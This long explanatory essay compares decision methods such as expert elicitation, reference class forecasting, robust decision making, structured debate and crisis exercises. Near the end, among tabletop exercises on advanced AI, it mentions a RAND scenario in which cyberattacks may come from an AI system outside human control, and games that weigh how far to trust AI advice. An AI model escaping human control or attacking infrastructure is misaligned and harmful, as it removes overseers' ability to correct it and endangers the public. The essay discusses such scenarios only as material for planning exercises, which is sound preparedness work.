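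If an expert answers 20 calibration questions and judges uncertainty perfectly, about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. To measure how far an expert departs from this, the organiser calculates

$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the share of true values that should fall in each of the four places, and $s_i$ is the share that did. A standard statistical table (for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into an accuracy score. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

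| | Below the low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high figure | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful expert | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Overconfident expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, since an expert could avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges. The overconfident expert's ranges should have contained the truth 90% of the time but did so only half the time. In the table, the careful expert's accuracy score is more than 4,000 times higher, so the overconfident expert would have almost no influence, however narrow their ranges were. The method can therefore make a panel's result depend almost entirely on one or two of its members.

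Many experts need this kind of check. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and early 2015. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they report that the weighted combination beat the equally weighted one in 32 of those studies. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the method.

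A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights, but the true answers to the questions that matter seldom become known in time. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the experts' combined judgments on the rest. Performance weighting still beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy with narrow ranges. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since it did slightly worse on accuracy alone.

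Researchers who don't work with Cooke have found less benefit from his method. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one question at a time and tested the weights on it. The method's scores dropped considerably, and it no longer clearly outperformed equal weighting. Both ways of combining experts did much better than relying on the single best expert.

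There is therefore a strong case for consulting several experts and a weaker one for weighting them by performance. The way their answers are combined also affects accuracy. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared other methods with averaging the experts' best guesses. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, then taking the middle of the result, reduced the prediction error by 29%. Doing the same with performance weights reduced it by 58%. An organisation can get the 29% reduction without any test questions, as long as it asks for ranges.

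Good test questions take time to write, and they help only if skill at answering them carries over to the real question. A volcanologist's estimates of past eruptions are probably a fair guide to their judgement about the next one. Such questions are much harder to find for disasters that have never happened, which is a problem for expert elicitation on AI risk. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, note that organisers have to balance best practice against the time and effort available.

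### Reference class forecasting

The tournament volunteers did best when they started from comparable cases. Reference class forecasting applies the same idea to the cost of a project. A planner finds similar completed projects, works out how far each exceeded its original estimate, and raises the new estimate accordingly.

Suppose a promoter says that a tram line will cost £100 million. Of ten comparable lines, one came in 5% under its estimate and one exactly on it, while the rest exceeded their estimates by 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 120%. The planner can read three different budgets from this record:

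| What the planner wants | Addition | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of staying within budget | 25% | £125 million |
| The average cost of such a line | 34.5% | £134.5 million |
| An 80% chance of staying within budget | 55% | £155 million |

The average is higher than the halfway figure because a few projects go very badly wrong. The difference can change the decision. If the line would bring benefits worth £130 million, it looks worthwhile at a cost of £100 million or £125 million, but on average it would lose money. A finance ministry with hundreds of projects should judge their value by the average. A city that has to finish one line from a fixed budget needs the highest of the three figures.

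*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that Britain required this kind of forecasting for major projects in 2003. In its 2004 guidance, the Department for Transport grouped transport schemes with similar risks and used completed projects to set an "uplift" for each group, a percentage to add to the cost estimate. Planners had to add 15% for roads and 40% for railways to have a 50% chance of staying within budget, or 32% for roads and 57% for railways to have an 80% chance.

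Bent Flyvbjerg, the method's best-known advocate, reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005 (*From Nobel Prize to project management*), but Park notes that the method did not catch on in the United States.

The best sign that the method works in Britain comes from the railways. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that estimates that included the uplifts and contingency allowances then in use rose by only 7% on average as projects moved through planning and construction. By comparison, the industry had needed an uplift of 40% to have an even chance of keeping to a budget.

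The 7% average does not prove that the uplifts improved cost control. Some projects could have doubled in cost while others cost less than expected. The contingency allowances also contributed, and there was no comparison group of railways planned without the uplifts. A larger budget may also encourage contractors to spend more. Still, the record is good on predicting what a railway will cost, which a minister needs to know when deciding whether to build it.

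The method works less well against deliberate understatement. Psychologists developed it to correct honest mistakes, but Park notes that researchers also attribute cost overruns to politics, since promoters want their projects approved. A promoter who knows that officials will add 40%, and that the government won't approve anything above £140 million, has a reason to estimate £100 million for a line they expect to cost £110 million. Officials can catch this only by examining the original estimate and updating the uplifts as new projects finish.

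The Department for Transport updated its optimism bias uplifts in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020). According to the department's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, the research firm Oxford Global Projects compared projects' results with the estimates officials had seen at successive approval points, covering delays and disappointing benefits as well as costs. Including benefits matters because a railway that keeps to its budget is still a poor investment if half the expected passengers never appear. Park notes that the Treasury had called for the method to cover timetables and benefits too, but the department had applied it only to costs.

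People can disagree about which past projects belong in the comparison group. A planner who picks only well-run projects will get a low uplift, and a project unlike any before it has no obvious group. Officials can limit the first problem by fixing the groups in advance, as the British guidance does, so that promoters cannot choose their own.

### Scoring the parts of a decision separately

Some decisions depend on weighing many considerations. A board thinking of buying another company has to consider the price, the target's managers, its technology and whether regulators will object. If the directors like the target's chief executive, they may judge everything else more favorably.

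In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose a remedy called the mediating assessments protocol. Before looking at the evidence, the leaders list the handful of factors that should determine the decision. Different people then assess each factor as independently as possible, scoring it against comparable cases. At the meeting, the leaders discuss one factor at a time and score it privately before and after the discussion, much as experts do in the IDEA procedure. They make an overall judgement only after they have seen all the scores, and can then use their intuition rather than a formula.

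The benefit depends on keeping the assessments independent. Suppose a board scores six factors out of 100, and each score has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the six scores has a typical error of about 4 points. If a shared first impression affects all six scores and gives their errors a correlation of 0.7, the typical error of the average is almost 9 points, only slightly less than that of a single score.

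The evidence comes mainly from hiring, where psychologists have long studied how unreliable interviewers are. Interviewers who ask every candidate the same questions and rate each quality separately predict job performance better than those who rely on a general impression. Kahneman and his colleagues say this research inspired their protocol, but they offer no controlled trial of it on acquisitions, budgets or government policy. Their later book *Noise*, from which *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* is an extract, illustrates the protocol with a fictitious company.

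Hiring is somewhat like these larger decisions because both require people to combine several qualities into one verdict. But an employer sees many candidates for similar jobs and later finds out how they performed, so it can learn which qualities to score. A government choosing how to respond to an invasion has no such series of similar cases to learn from, and may leave the most important factor off its list. The protocol takes few resources, so it is reasonable to use it before anyone has run a trial, as long as leaders don't mistake a neat set of scores for evidence that they chose the right factors.

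### Robust decision making

All these methods end in a best estimate or an overall judgement. Robust decision making is for cases in which the people involved can't agree on the probabilities. Planners call this deep uncertainty, and according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), it also involves conflicting goals. Robert Lempert, one of the method's developers, argues that waiting for better predictions in such cases can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. He writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that the method is meant to produce better decisions without better predictions.

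Planners first agree on what would count as failure. They use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without saying how likely each future is. Then they search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common. Finally, they look for changes that would help the plan work in those conditions, and ask whether the changes are worth their cost. Without a computer, people can still imagine how a plan could fail, but they will consider far fewer possibilities.

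Suppose water managers test a plan in 400 futures. The plan fails in 90 of the 100 futures where the river's average flow falls below a certain level, but in only six of the other 300. The managers learn that the plan's success depends almost entirely on whether the flow stays above that level. The 96 failures don't mean that the plan has a 24% chance of failing, because the managers chose the futures to cover a wide range of conditions, not to reflect how likely each one is.

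A stronger plan costs 10 more and fails in 30 of the dry futures and three of the others. If failure costs 100 and $p$ is the probability of a dry future, the expected losses are:

$$\text{Original plan: } 90p + 2(1-p) \qquad \text{Stronger plan: } 10 + 30p + 1(1-p)$$

The stronger plan is better whenever $p$, the chance of a dry future, is above about 15%. A hydrologist who puts $p$ at 20% and a campaigner who puts it at 60% can therefore agree on the stronger plan. Someone who puts it at 5% will still disagree, but the argument is now only about whether $p$ is above 15%.

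Planners have used the method on the Colorado River, whose water seven American states share. In January 2010, the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's major dams, began studying how the river could meet people's needs over the next 50 years. The research institute RAND joined two years later. Its analysts identified the conditions in which the system would be vulnerable and helped the states compare ways to reduce the risk.

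The bureau has since used related methods to compare rules for running the reservoirs after 2026. One of its tests of failure is whether Lake Powell drops below 3,490 feet above sea level, the lowest level at which its dam can generate power. Planners used to report the percentage of simulated futures in which that happened. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that this kind of risk analysis is of limited use under deep uncertainty, because the percentage depends on which futures are chosen. A plan looks much safer in futures that resemble the wet decades of the last century than in futures that resemble the recent drought, and the states do not agree on which to expect.

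Callihan reports in *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* that, for the final version of its analysis, the bureau tested each set of rules against 400 sequences of river flow that systematically cover a broad range. The results let officials examine when each set of rules would hold up or fail. States that disagree about the climate can at least see which future conditions each of them is counting on.

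The bureau's return to these methods more than a decade after the first study suggests that its planners find them useful, but it does not show that the methods improve how the river is managed. No one will know for decades how well the new rules work, and even then no one will be able to see what would have happened under other rules. Good analysis also may not change decisions, since a minister could receive an excellent account of a plan's weaknesses and approve the plan unchanged. *Use of scenarios in transport modelling*, a review of British transport planning, called for more work on how such analysis influences policy and for formal evaluation of the scenarios that planners use.

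The method also misses any way for the plan to fail that the computer model leaves out, no matter how many futures are tested. The result depends heavily on who defines failure, since a farmer, a power company and a city may each care about a different water level.

### Which method for which decision?

The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much the evidence favours them. Their records are hard to compare because researchers can check a cost estimate within a few years but may never be able to check a 50-year water plan.

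| Method | Evidence | Kind of decision it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation | Checks against known answers in dozens of studies; combining experts clearly helps, weighting them may | One that depends on a quantity nobody has measured, in a field with real experts |
| Reference class forecasting | Good accuracy in British rail estimates, without a comparison group | A project with many finished counterparts |
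| Separate scoring | Good in hiring, little elsewhere | A choice among options with several merits and drawbacks |
| Robust decision making | Case studies and repeated use, no test of whether decisions improved | A long-lasting commitment when people dispute the probabilities |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Randomised trials with little or no gain in accuracy | Explaining an event, mainly as a record of the reasoning |

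A leader can combine these methods. A government planning a flood barrier could estimate its cost from past barriers, ask a panel of experts how quickly the sea will rise, and test the design in scenarios where the panel is wrong. The cost estimate might take days if the records exist. Running a panel and building a model to test the design take much longer, so they suit decisions that officials can see coming. A minister who has to decide by evening can use their results only if someone started the work months before.

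The better-tested methods are poorly suited to decisions about advanced AI. No group of finished projects resembles building a superintelligent system, and there are few relevant questions on which to test experts' accuracy. Amodei and Lifland, who disagree about whether researchers will learn to align such systems in time, could still use the logic of robust decision making. They would have to specify which conditions would make a plan to continue fail, and how likely those conditions must be before each of them would stop. But AI companies lack the century of records and the trusted model that the Colorado River's planners have.

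## Do structured debate and crisis exercises improve leaders' choices?

Leaders who have no record of similar decisions and no model they trust can still rehearse a crisis they fear or have their advisers debate the options before they decide. The best-known argument for doing so comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that able, friendly advisers can agree on a disastrous plan because nobody wants to dissent.

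### Groupthink

Janis used "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close group want unanimity so much that they stop appraising alternatives realistically. They overrate the group, explain away warnings, and pressure anyone who objects. People with doubts keep quiet, and the others take their silence for agreement.

Janis's main example was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 President Kennedy let about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles invade Cuba. Fidel Castro's forces defeated them in three days. Kennedy's advisers had accepted that the exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed, though the mountains were about 80 miles away, beyond a swamp. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, opposed the plan in memos but said little in the meetings, and the president's brother Robert told him to stop objecting. The military chiefs had told Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance".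 The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

Eighteen months later, Kennedy and many of the same advisers faced Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. This time they set rank aside, split into smaller groups that criticised each other's plans, and questioned outside experts. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would not simply defer to him. The advisers had at first leaned towards an air strike, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis gave much of the credit to the procedure, since the people were largely the same.

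Later evidence complicates both stories. Roderick Kramer, who reviewed the newer records in 1998, argued that Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs landing largely for political reasons, because cancelling a plan inherited from the previous administration would have made a new president look weak. In the missile crisis, Kennedy's secret tape recordings show that most of the advisers opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones. Kennedy promised the trade anyway, after consulting only a few of them, and kept it secret from the rest. So an important part of the settlement came from outside the group debate that Janis admired.

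Laboratory experiments have supported some of Janis's account, but not the part about friendship. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave small teams of students a problem to solve and trained some team leaders to state their own preference early and discourage discussion. Those teams proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members knew and liked each other made no clear difference. In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow found a similar pattern in historical crises, linking errors in handling information to five conditions: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, an inflated opinion of the group, closed minds, and pressure to conform. These results suggest that leaders need not avoid working with friends, but should hear the advice before announcing a preference.

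### Scoring the process against the outcome

Two famous cases can't show whether careful procedure usually leads to better results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, therefore examined how American presidents handled 19 crises between 1945 and 1975. For each crisis they counted how many of seven faults the president's group had shown:

- It considered too few options.
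- It neglected some of its own objectives.
- It did not examine the risks of the option it preferred.
- It searched poorly for information.
- It favoured information that supported its preference.
- It never went back to options it had rejected.
- It made no proper plans for carrying out the decision or for things going wrong.

Outside experts rated how each crisis turned out for American interests and whether it increased international conflict. Crises with more faults tended to turn out worse on both measures, with correlations a little above 0.6 (1 would mean that the number of faults predicted the outcome perfectly). With only 19 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85.

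Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, repeated the study on 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes, and coded the process themselves from published case studies. Both the group's structure and how it handled information were related to the outcomes. The leaders' situation made very little difference, which counts against the idea that leaders follow good procedure only when a crisis is easy. Schafer and Crichlow later extended the work to 39 cases across nine administrations in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, and again concluded that the process significantly affects results.

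The main weakness of all this work is hindsight. Different people rated the outcomes and coded the process, which is a real safeguard, but the coders relied on histories written by people who knew how each crisis had ended. The students in Baron and Hershey's study thought worse of a physician's reasoning when the patient died, and a historian explaining a fiasco will look harder for ignored warnings than one explaining a success.

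This bias alone could produce most of the correlation. Suppose that coders study 20 crises, ten of which ended badly, and that procedure had no effect on the outcomes. The crises that ended well and those that ended badly both really had three procedural faults on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the histories of the failures lead coders to find two extra faults in each, the correlation between faults and bad outcomes will be about 0.55. If they find only one extra fault, it will be about 0.3. Coders could avoid the problem by working only from papers written before anyone knew the outcome, though someone would have to remove details that identify the crisis.

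The missile crisis shows how much the coding depends on the sources. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, compared the 1987 coding with newly available evidence, found that the original sources were incomplete, and questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. In the same issue, *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1989) accused Welch of major errors. Specialists disagree about the process even in the best-documented of the 19 crises, so the scores for the others are probably rough.

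Beckner's *Decision-Making during Crisis* compared the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Vietnam under Kennedy, which kept the president constant. It found poorer decision processes where there was more groupthink. That is close to true by definition, because ignoring warnings counts as a sign of both groupthink and a poor process. Overall, the historical studies make it likely that careless procedure does harm, but they do not show how much a leader would gain by fixing it.

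### Do groups correct their members' biases?

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that can push a country towards war: thinking less of a proposal because a rival made it (reactive devaluation), assuming that a rival did harm on purpose, and being willing to gamble to avoid a certain loss.

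The groups were just as biased as individuals. It made no significant difference whether one member had the final say or the group decided together. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

The result makes sense because discussion removes an error only if someone in the room doesn't share it. If five people each have an independent 60% chance of preferring the wrong option, a majority vote will choose it 68% of the time. Pooling judgments cancels random errors, as it did in the forecasting tournaments, but it doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares.

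Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea". In the same article, the researchers suggested that group discussion would probably not have made Vladimir Putin less willing to take military risks after the invasion of Ukraine went badly. This extrapolates a long way from experiments with members of the public, because real advisers know more about the subject and have careers that depend on the leader. Still, a prime minister should not assume that taking a decision to a committee will cancel out their own biases.

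Groups make better decisions when their members start out disagreeing. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) divided the facts about several job candidates among the members of small groups, so that a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members began with different favourites found the best candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even when no member had initially favoured that candidate. Disagreement probably helped because people who disagree talk for longer and share more of what they know.

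### Competing advisers and devil's advocates

In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system he called "multiple advocacy," in which advisers with different views argue in front of the president, who listens like a magistrate before deciding. A manager, usually the national security adviser, argues for no option but makes sure that every serious one has a capable advocate. George thought the system would work only if the advocates were roughly equal in influence, information and skill, if the president took part, and if there was enough time for debate.

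These conditions are hard to meet. For *Rapid policy making* (2025), Dzimwasha, Davison and Hodgkin surveyed 135 British policy officials and interviewed 32 civil servants and researchers about urgent work that falls short of a real emergency. Officials described ministers who wanted something to announce and had no patience for a full comparison of options. One said that "red risks in the register are frequently dismissed". Fear of leaks also kept out the people most likely to see a flaw. The British government wrote its first detailed plan for Universal Credit within six months of taking office, without initially involving the technical and operational experts. By the time Iain Duncan Smith commissioned an outside red team to examine the scheme, the government had already announced its basic design.

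Competing advisers also need a leader who can judge their arguments. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders compared the American decisions to fight Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Several of the same people advised both presidents, but George H. W. Bush had far more foreign policy experience than George W. Bush. Saunders argues that experienced leaders can supervise their advisers better, and that advisers prepare more carefully when they expect hard questions. The comparison suggests that expert advisers may not make up for a leader's inexperience, but it can't prove this, because it covers only two wars and the attacks of September 11 had changed much else by 2003.

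If nobody disagrees, a leader can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. Experiments suggest that this helps somewhat. Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in 1990 and found that people made better decisions when an expert's recommendation came with a critique than when it came alone. David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate produced better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions, which may explain why leaders seldom ask for more argument.

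Sincere dissenters seem to be more useful than appointed ones. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups with a member who really disagreed produced more original solutions than groups with a member who was only playing devil's advocate. In related work, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. The researchers counted and judged people's ideas, so the results do not show that sincere dissent improves decisions about a war or a product launch.

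Leaders can treat a sincere dissenter as if he were only playing devil's advocate. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed President Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War. Johnson's circle came to treat him as its official devil's advocate, which let them listen politely, feel that they had heard the other side and carry on. A leader can make this less likely by asking what evidence would show that the dissenter is right and having someone look for it.

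### Imagining that the plan has failed

Leaders can also ask people who like a plan to attack it. In a "premortem", popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader tells the team to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. Each person privately writes down why. The leader goes around the room, taking one reason at a time, and the team changes the plan to deal with the most serious problems. Because everyone has to give a reason, nobody looks disloyal for criticizing the plan.

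In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it was certain. It mattered little whether they imagined the event in the past or the future. Klein wrote in 2007, based on this experiment, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The experiment does not support so strong a claim, because it counted the reasons people gave without measuring whether they were correct.

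Klein later tested the full premortem technique with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins (2010). Students read a university's plan for handling a flu epidemic and criticised it in one of several ways. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons. Losing confidence is helpful if the plan was weak and people were too sure of it, but the researchers could not find out how well the plan would have worked. A premortem takes less than an hour, so a team can reasonably try it without stronger evidence, as long as somebody has the authority to change the plan afterwards.

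### Challenge in the British pandemic response

Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 has produced the most detailed recent account of how ministers take advice under pressure. Before COVID-19, the country's only pandemic strategy was for influenza. Officials thought they could adapt it to other diseases and used the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024). Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer for most of the preceding decade, could not recall a debate about including other kinds of pandemic. The health service had separate plans to test for, trace and isolate rare, very deadly infections, but nobody had prepared to do this on a national scale, so neither these plans nor the flu strategy covered COVID-19.

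The UK Covid inquiry called groupthink a "systemic flaw" that affected officials, experts and ministers, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*. It recommended that red teams from outside government examine the evidence, plans and advice for large emergencies. A red team should include both experts and people who know little about the subject but are good at finding holes in an argument. Ministers should hear its views directly, so that they decide policy themselves rather than accept an internal consensus. An outsider might well have asked what would happen if the next pandemic was not flu. But researchers have not tested red teams by giving them to some ministers and not others, so the recommendation rests on a diagnosis of what went wrong rather than a measured benefit.

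#### What ministers heard from scientists

During the pandemic, ministers got most of their scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times in about two years. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her second report as inquiry chair, Hallett (2025) judges that SAGE's advice was high quality but finds several problems in how it reached ministers.

SAGE's minutes gave a single central view and left out minority opinions. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse said this gave ministers too few options and steered them toward a particular course. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would ask the chief advisers which to believe, and would then be relying on one person's view instead of one that many scientists had tested. The chief advisers also described the range of opinion in person,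 but that helped only those in the room. Hallett sided mostly with Van-Tam. Her report recommends keeping the consensus but stating how confident the group is, explaining why it is uncertain, and giving ministers several options. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, agreed that SAGE should have stated from the start whether its confidence was high or low.

Advisers also guessed at what ministers would accept. John Edmunds, a disease modeller, told the inquiry that the modelling group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers had not made their aims clear, so some options received little analysis even though no one had yet rejected them. This could happen without members of a close group pressuring each other.

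Ministers often misunderstood what they did receive. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in July 2020 that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had struggled with "the whole concept of doubling times". If infections double every three and a half days, waiting a week quadruples them. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling indicates that locking down on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Ministers also mistook scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts. When events turned out differently, the press and some politicians attacked the modellers.

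More dissent would not necessarily have helped. On 20 September 2020 Johnson met scientists who disagreed with the mainstream advice, including Sweden's state epidemiologist, a step Janis would presumably have approved of. But the inquiry concluded that the restrictions the government then imposed were too weak, and that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or even prevented the long one that began on 5 November. Johnson may have made the same decision without the meeting. Still, a leader who dislikes the majority's advice can use dissenters to avoid it, and requiring dissent does not show the leader which side is right.

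The UK's four governments organised their decision-making differently. The table is based on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

| Government | Who decided | Autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK (for England) | Cabinet often sidelined; a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre | Weak restrictions despite warnings, then a national lockdown |
| Scotland | A small group of ministers | Quick, strict local measures; no nationwide lockdown |
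| Wales | The full cabinet, mostly by consensus | Acted 18 days after advice that more restrictions were needed |
| Northern Ireland | Largely independent departments, with political disputes | Four weeks of restrictions, despite advice to have six |

The two governments with the most disorderly processes did badly, as Herek and colleagues would have predicted. But Wales, where the whole cabinet took part, acted too late, while Scotland's small group moved quickly. Four governments that shared much of the same scientific advice are not a proper test, but they illustrate that full discussion takes time, and in an epidemic delay can do more damage than a somewhat worse choice.

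#### What the government accepted

The UK government accepted the idea of more challenge but kept much of the control over it. In January 2025 it promised to strengthen red teams but did not mention bringing them in from outside, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) announced a red-team pilot for that autumn and a larger capability, under the Government Office for Science, by autumn 2026. The Cabinet Office and other departments would use this capability "on a case by case basis". Officials would therefore decide whether a red team reviews their own plans, and those who most need one may be the least likely to ask.

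The government also rejected the inquiry's proposal for an independent statutory body to scrutinise preparations. It chose expert panels with chairs from outside government, which would examine each major risk in turn from April 2026 and publish their conclusions unless security prevented it. Ministers were to begin crisis training in July 2025.

The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with the recommendations in Hallett's second report. It adopted a default structure for long emergencies, with one committee of ministers for strategy and another for operations. Hallett had also called for open applications to a register of scientific advisers, to widen the range of people consulted. The government said it would improve the existing register in 2026 but treated open applications as a longer-term ambition. It concentrated on the 19 formal recommendations and passed the report's other findings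 to policy teams. These included the advice to record confidence and uncertainty in SAGE's minutes, although following it would take almost no effort.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

A tabletop exercise tests people and plans together before a crisis. The organisers first decide what they want to learn, for example whether ministers know who has the power to shut down a data centre. They then write a scenario and assign roles, such as president, defence secretary, head of an AI company or foreign leader. Experts often play these roles, but officials can also play themselves.

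The facilitators open by briefing the players on a crisis, such as the theft of a powerful AI model. Players discuss it for a fixed time, often under an hour, and say what they would do. The facilitators work out the consequences using written rules, dice or their own judgement, then give the players new information, called an "inject". The thief might turn out to be an employee, or a newspaper might publish the story. After several rounds, everyone discusses what went wrong and what they would need in a real crisis. Someone writes this up, ideally naming a person responsible for fixing each problem.

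An exercise can reveal a gap no one had thought to look for. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design Cold War games, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent in a game may do one of those things. An exercise cannot show how likely a crisis is or which response works best, because the organisers chose the scenario and the players followed only one path through it. As with the simulated futures in robust decision making, the share of games that end badly is not the probability of a bad outcome in reality.

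Leaders have sometimes taken part in war games and then ignored the result. In September 1964, senior American officials, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, played Sigma II, a game about Vietnam. In the game, bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give in. President Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign six months later. Proud Prophet, a secret exercise in 1983, may have had more influence. The American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, took part, and it ended in an enormous simulated nuclear war. The strategist Paul Bracken credits it with ending serious talk in the administration of fighting a limited nuclear war. This is hard to check because many other things were changing American nuclear policy at the time.

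### A rehearsal for a pandemic

In October 2016 Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic for about 950 people from central government, the health service and local agencies. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic. Care homes and hospitals, for instance, would have struggled with the number of patients. Earlier that year a smaller exercise, Alice, rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and raised questions about protective equipment, quarantine and contact tracing.

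Cygnus produced 22 lessons. By June 2020, after the first wave of COVID-19 had peaked, officials had fully dealt with only eight of them, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The work did produce draft emergency legislation that Parliament could pass quickly in March 2020. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials had generally not properly heeded the lessons of past exercises or carried out the actions they called for.

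Exercises can even do harm if leaders assume that holding one makes them prepared. The inquiry lists the widespread belief that Britain was ready for a pandemic among the reasons for the slow start in 2020. An exercise that has found 22 problems should make ministers less confident, but only if they learn how many remain unfixed.

The inquiry asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government did not promise that, but it held a very large one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. It also planned a major national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, though not always on a pandemic. It has used early findings from Pegasus in a new pandemic strategy and promised a public report for winter 2026. The Cabinet Office says that such reports can take up to 12 months. In the meantime, a public list of the problems not yet fixed would help Parliament question the government.

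### Exercises on advanced AI

The longest series of AI exercises is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers connected with the University of Cambridge helped create. Players act as governments and AI companies over several imagined years, and decide how much to spend on making AI more capable and how much on safety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what the facilitators learned from 43 games with players from government, technology companies and universities.

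Teams usually ended up racing each other. Outcomes that were good for everyone almost always required rivals to coordinate despite strong reasons to compete. This fits the earlier example in which an agreement between rivals did far more good than a better test for flaws. But the two are not independent evidence, because somebody chose the rules in both cases, and a game that rewards speed and makes unsafe AI dangerous will tend to produce a destructive race. The facilitators also drew their conclusions from watching the games, not from an experiment that changed one rule at a time.

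RAND has run exercises in which participants play senior American national security officials. In a 2025 scenario called "Robot Insurgency", cyberattacks strike the United States, and at first nobody knows whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system outside human control is responsible. The participants' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed. Officials could act on that finding even if they don't think the scenario is likely, because they would need to trace the source of any large automated attack.

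The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario that Vice President Vance read. In its games, one player typically plays the part of the AI systems, so the others have to decide how far to trust the AIs' advice and research. The exercises affected the scenario, and so reached a senior politician less directly than if he had played, but a busy leader is more likely to read something than to give up a day for a game.

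None of these projects has published a comparison between the later decisions of officials who played and those of similar officials who did not. Players often find exercises vivid and useful, but many participants in Cygnus presumably did too. More officials usually want a place than a game can hold, so organisers could get some evidence cheaply by drawing lots for places. Six months later, they could check whether the officials who played were more likely than those who missed out to have written a contingency plan, arranged a contact at an AI company or asked for a legal power they lacked.

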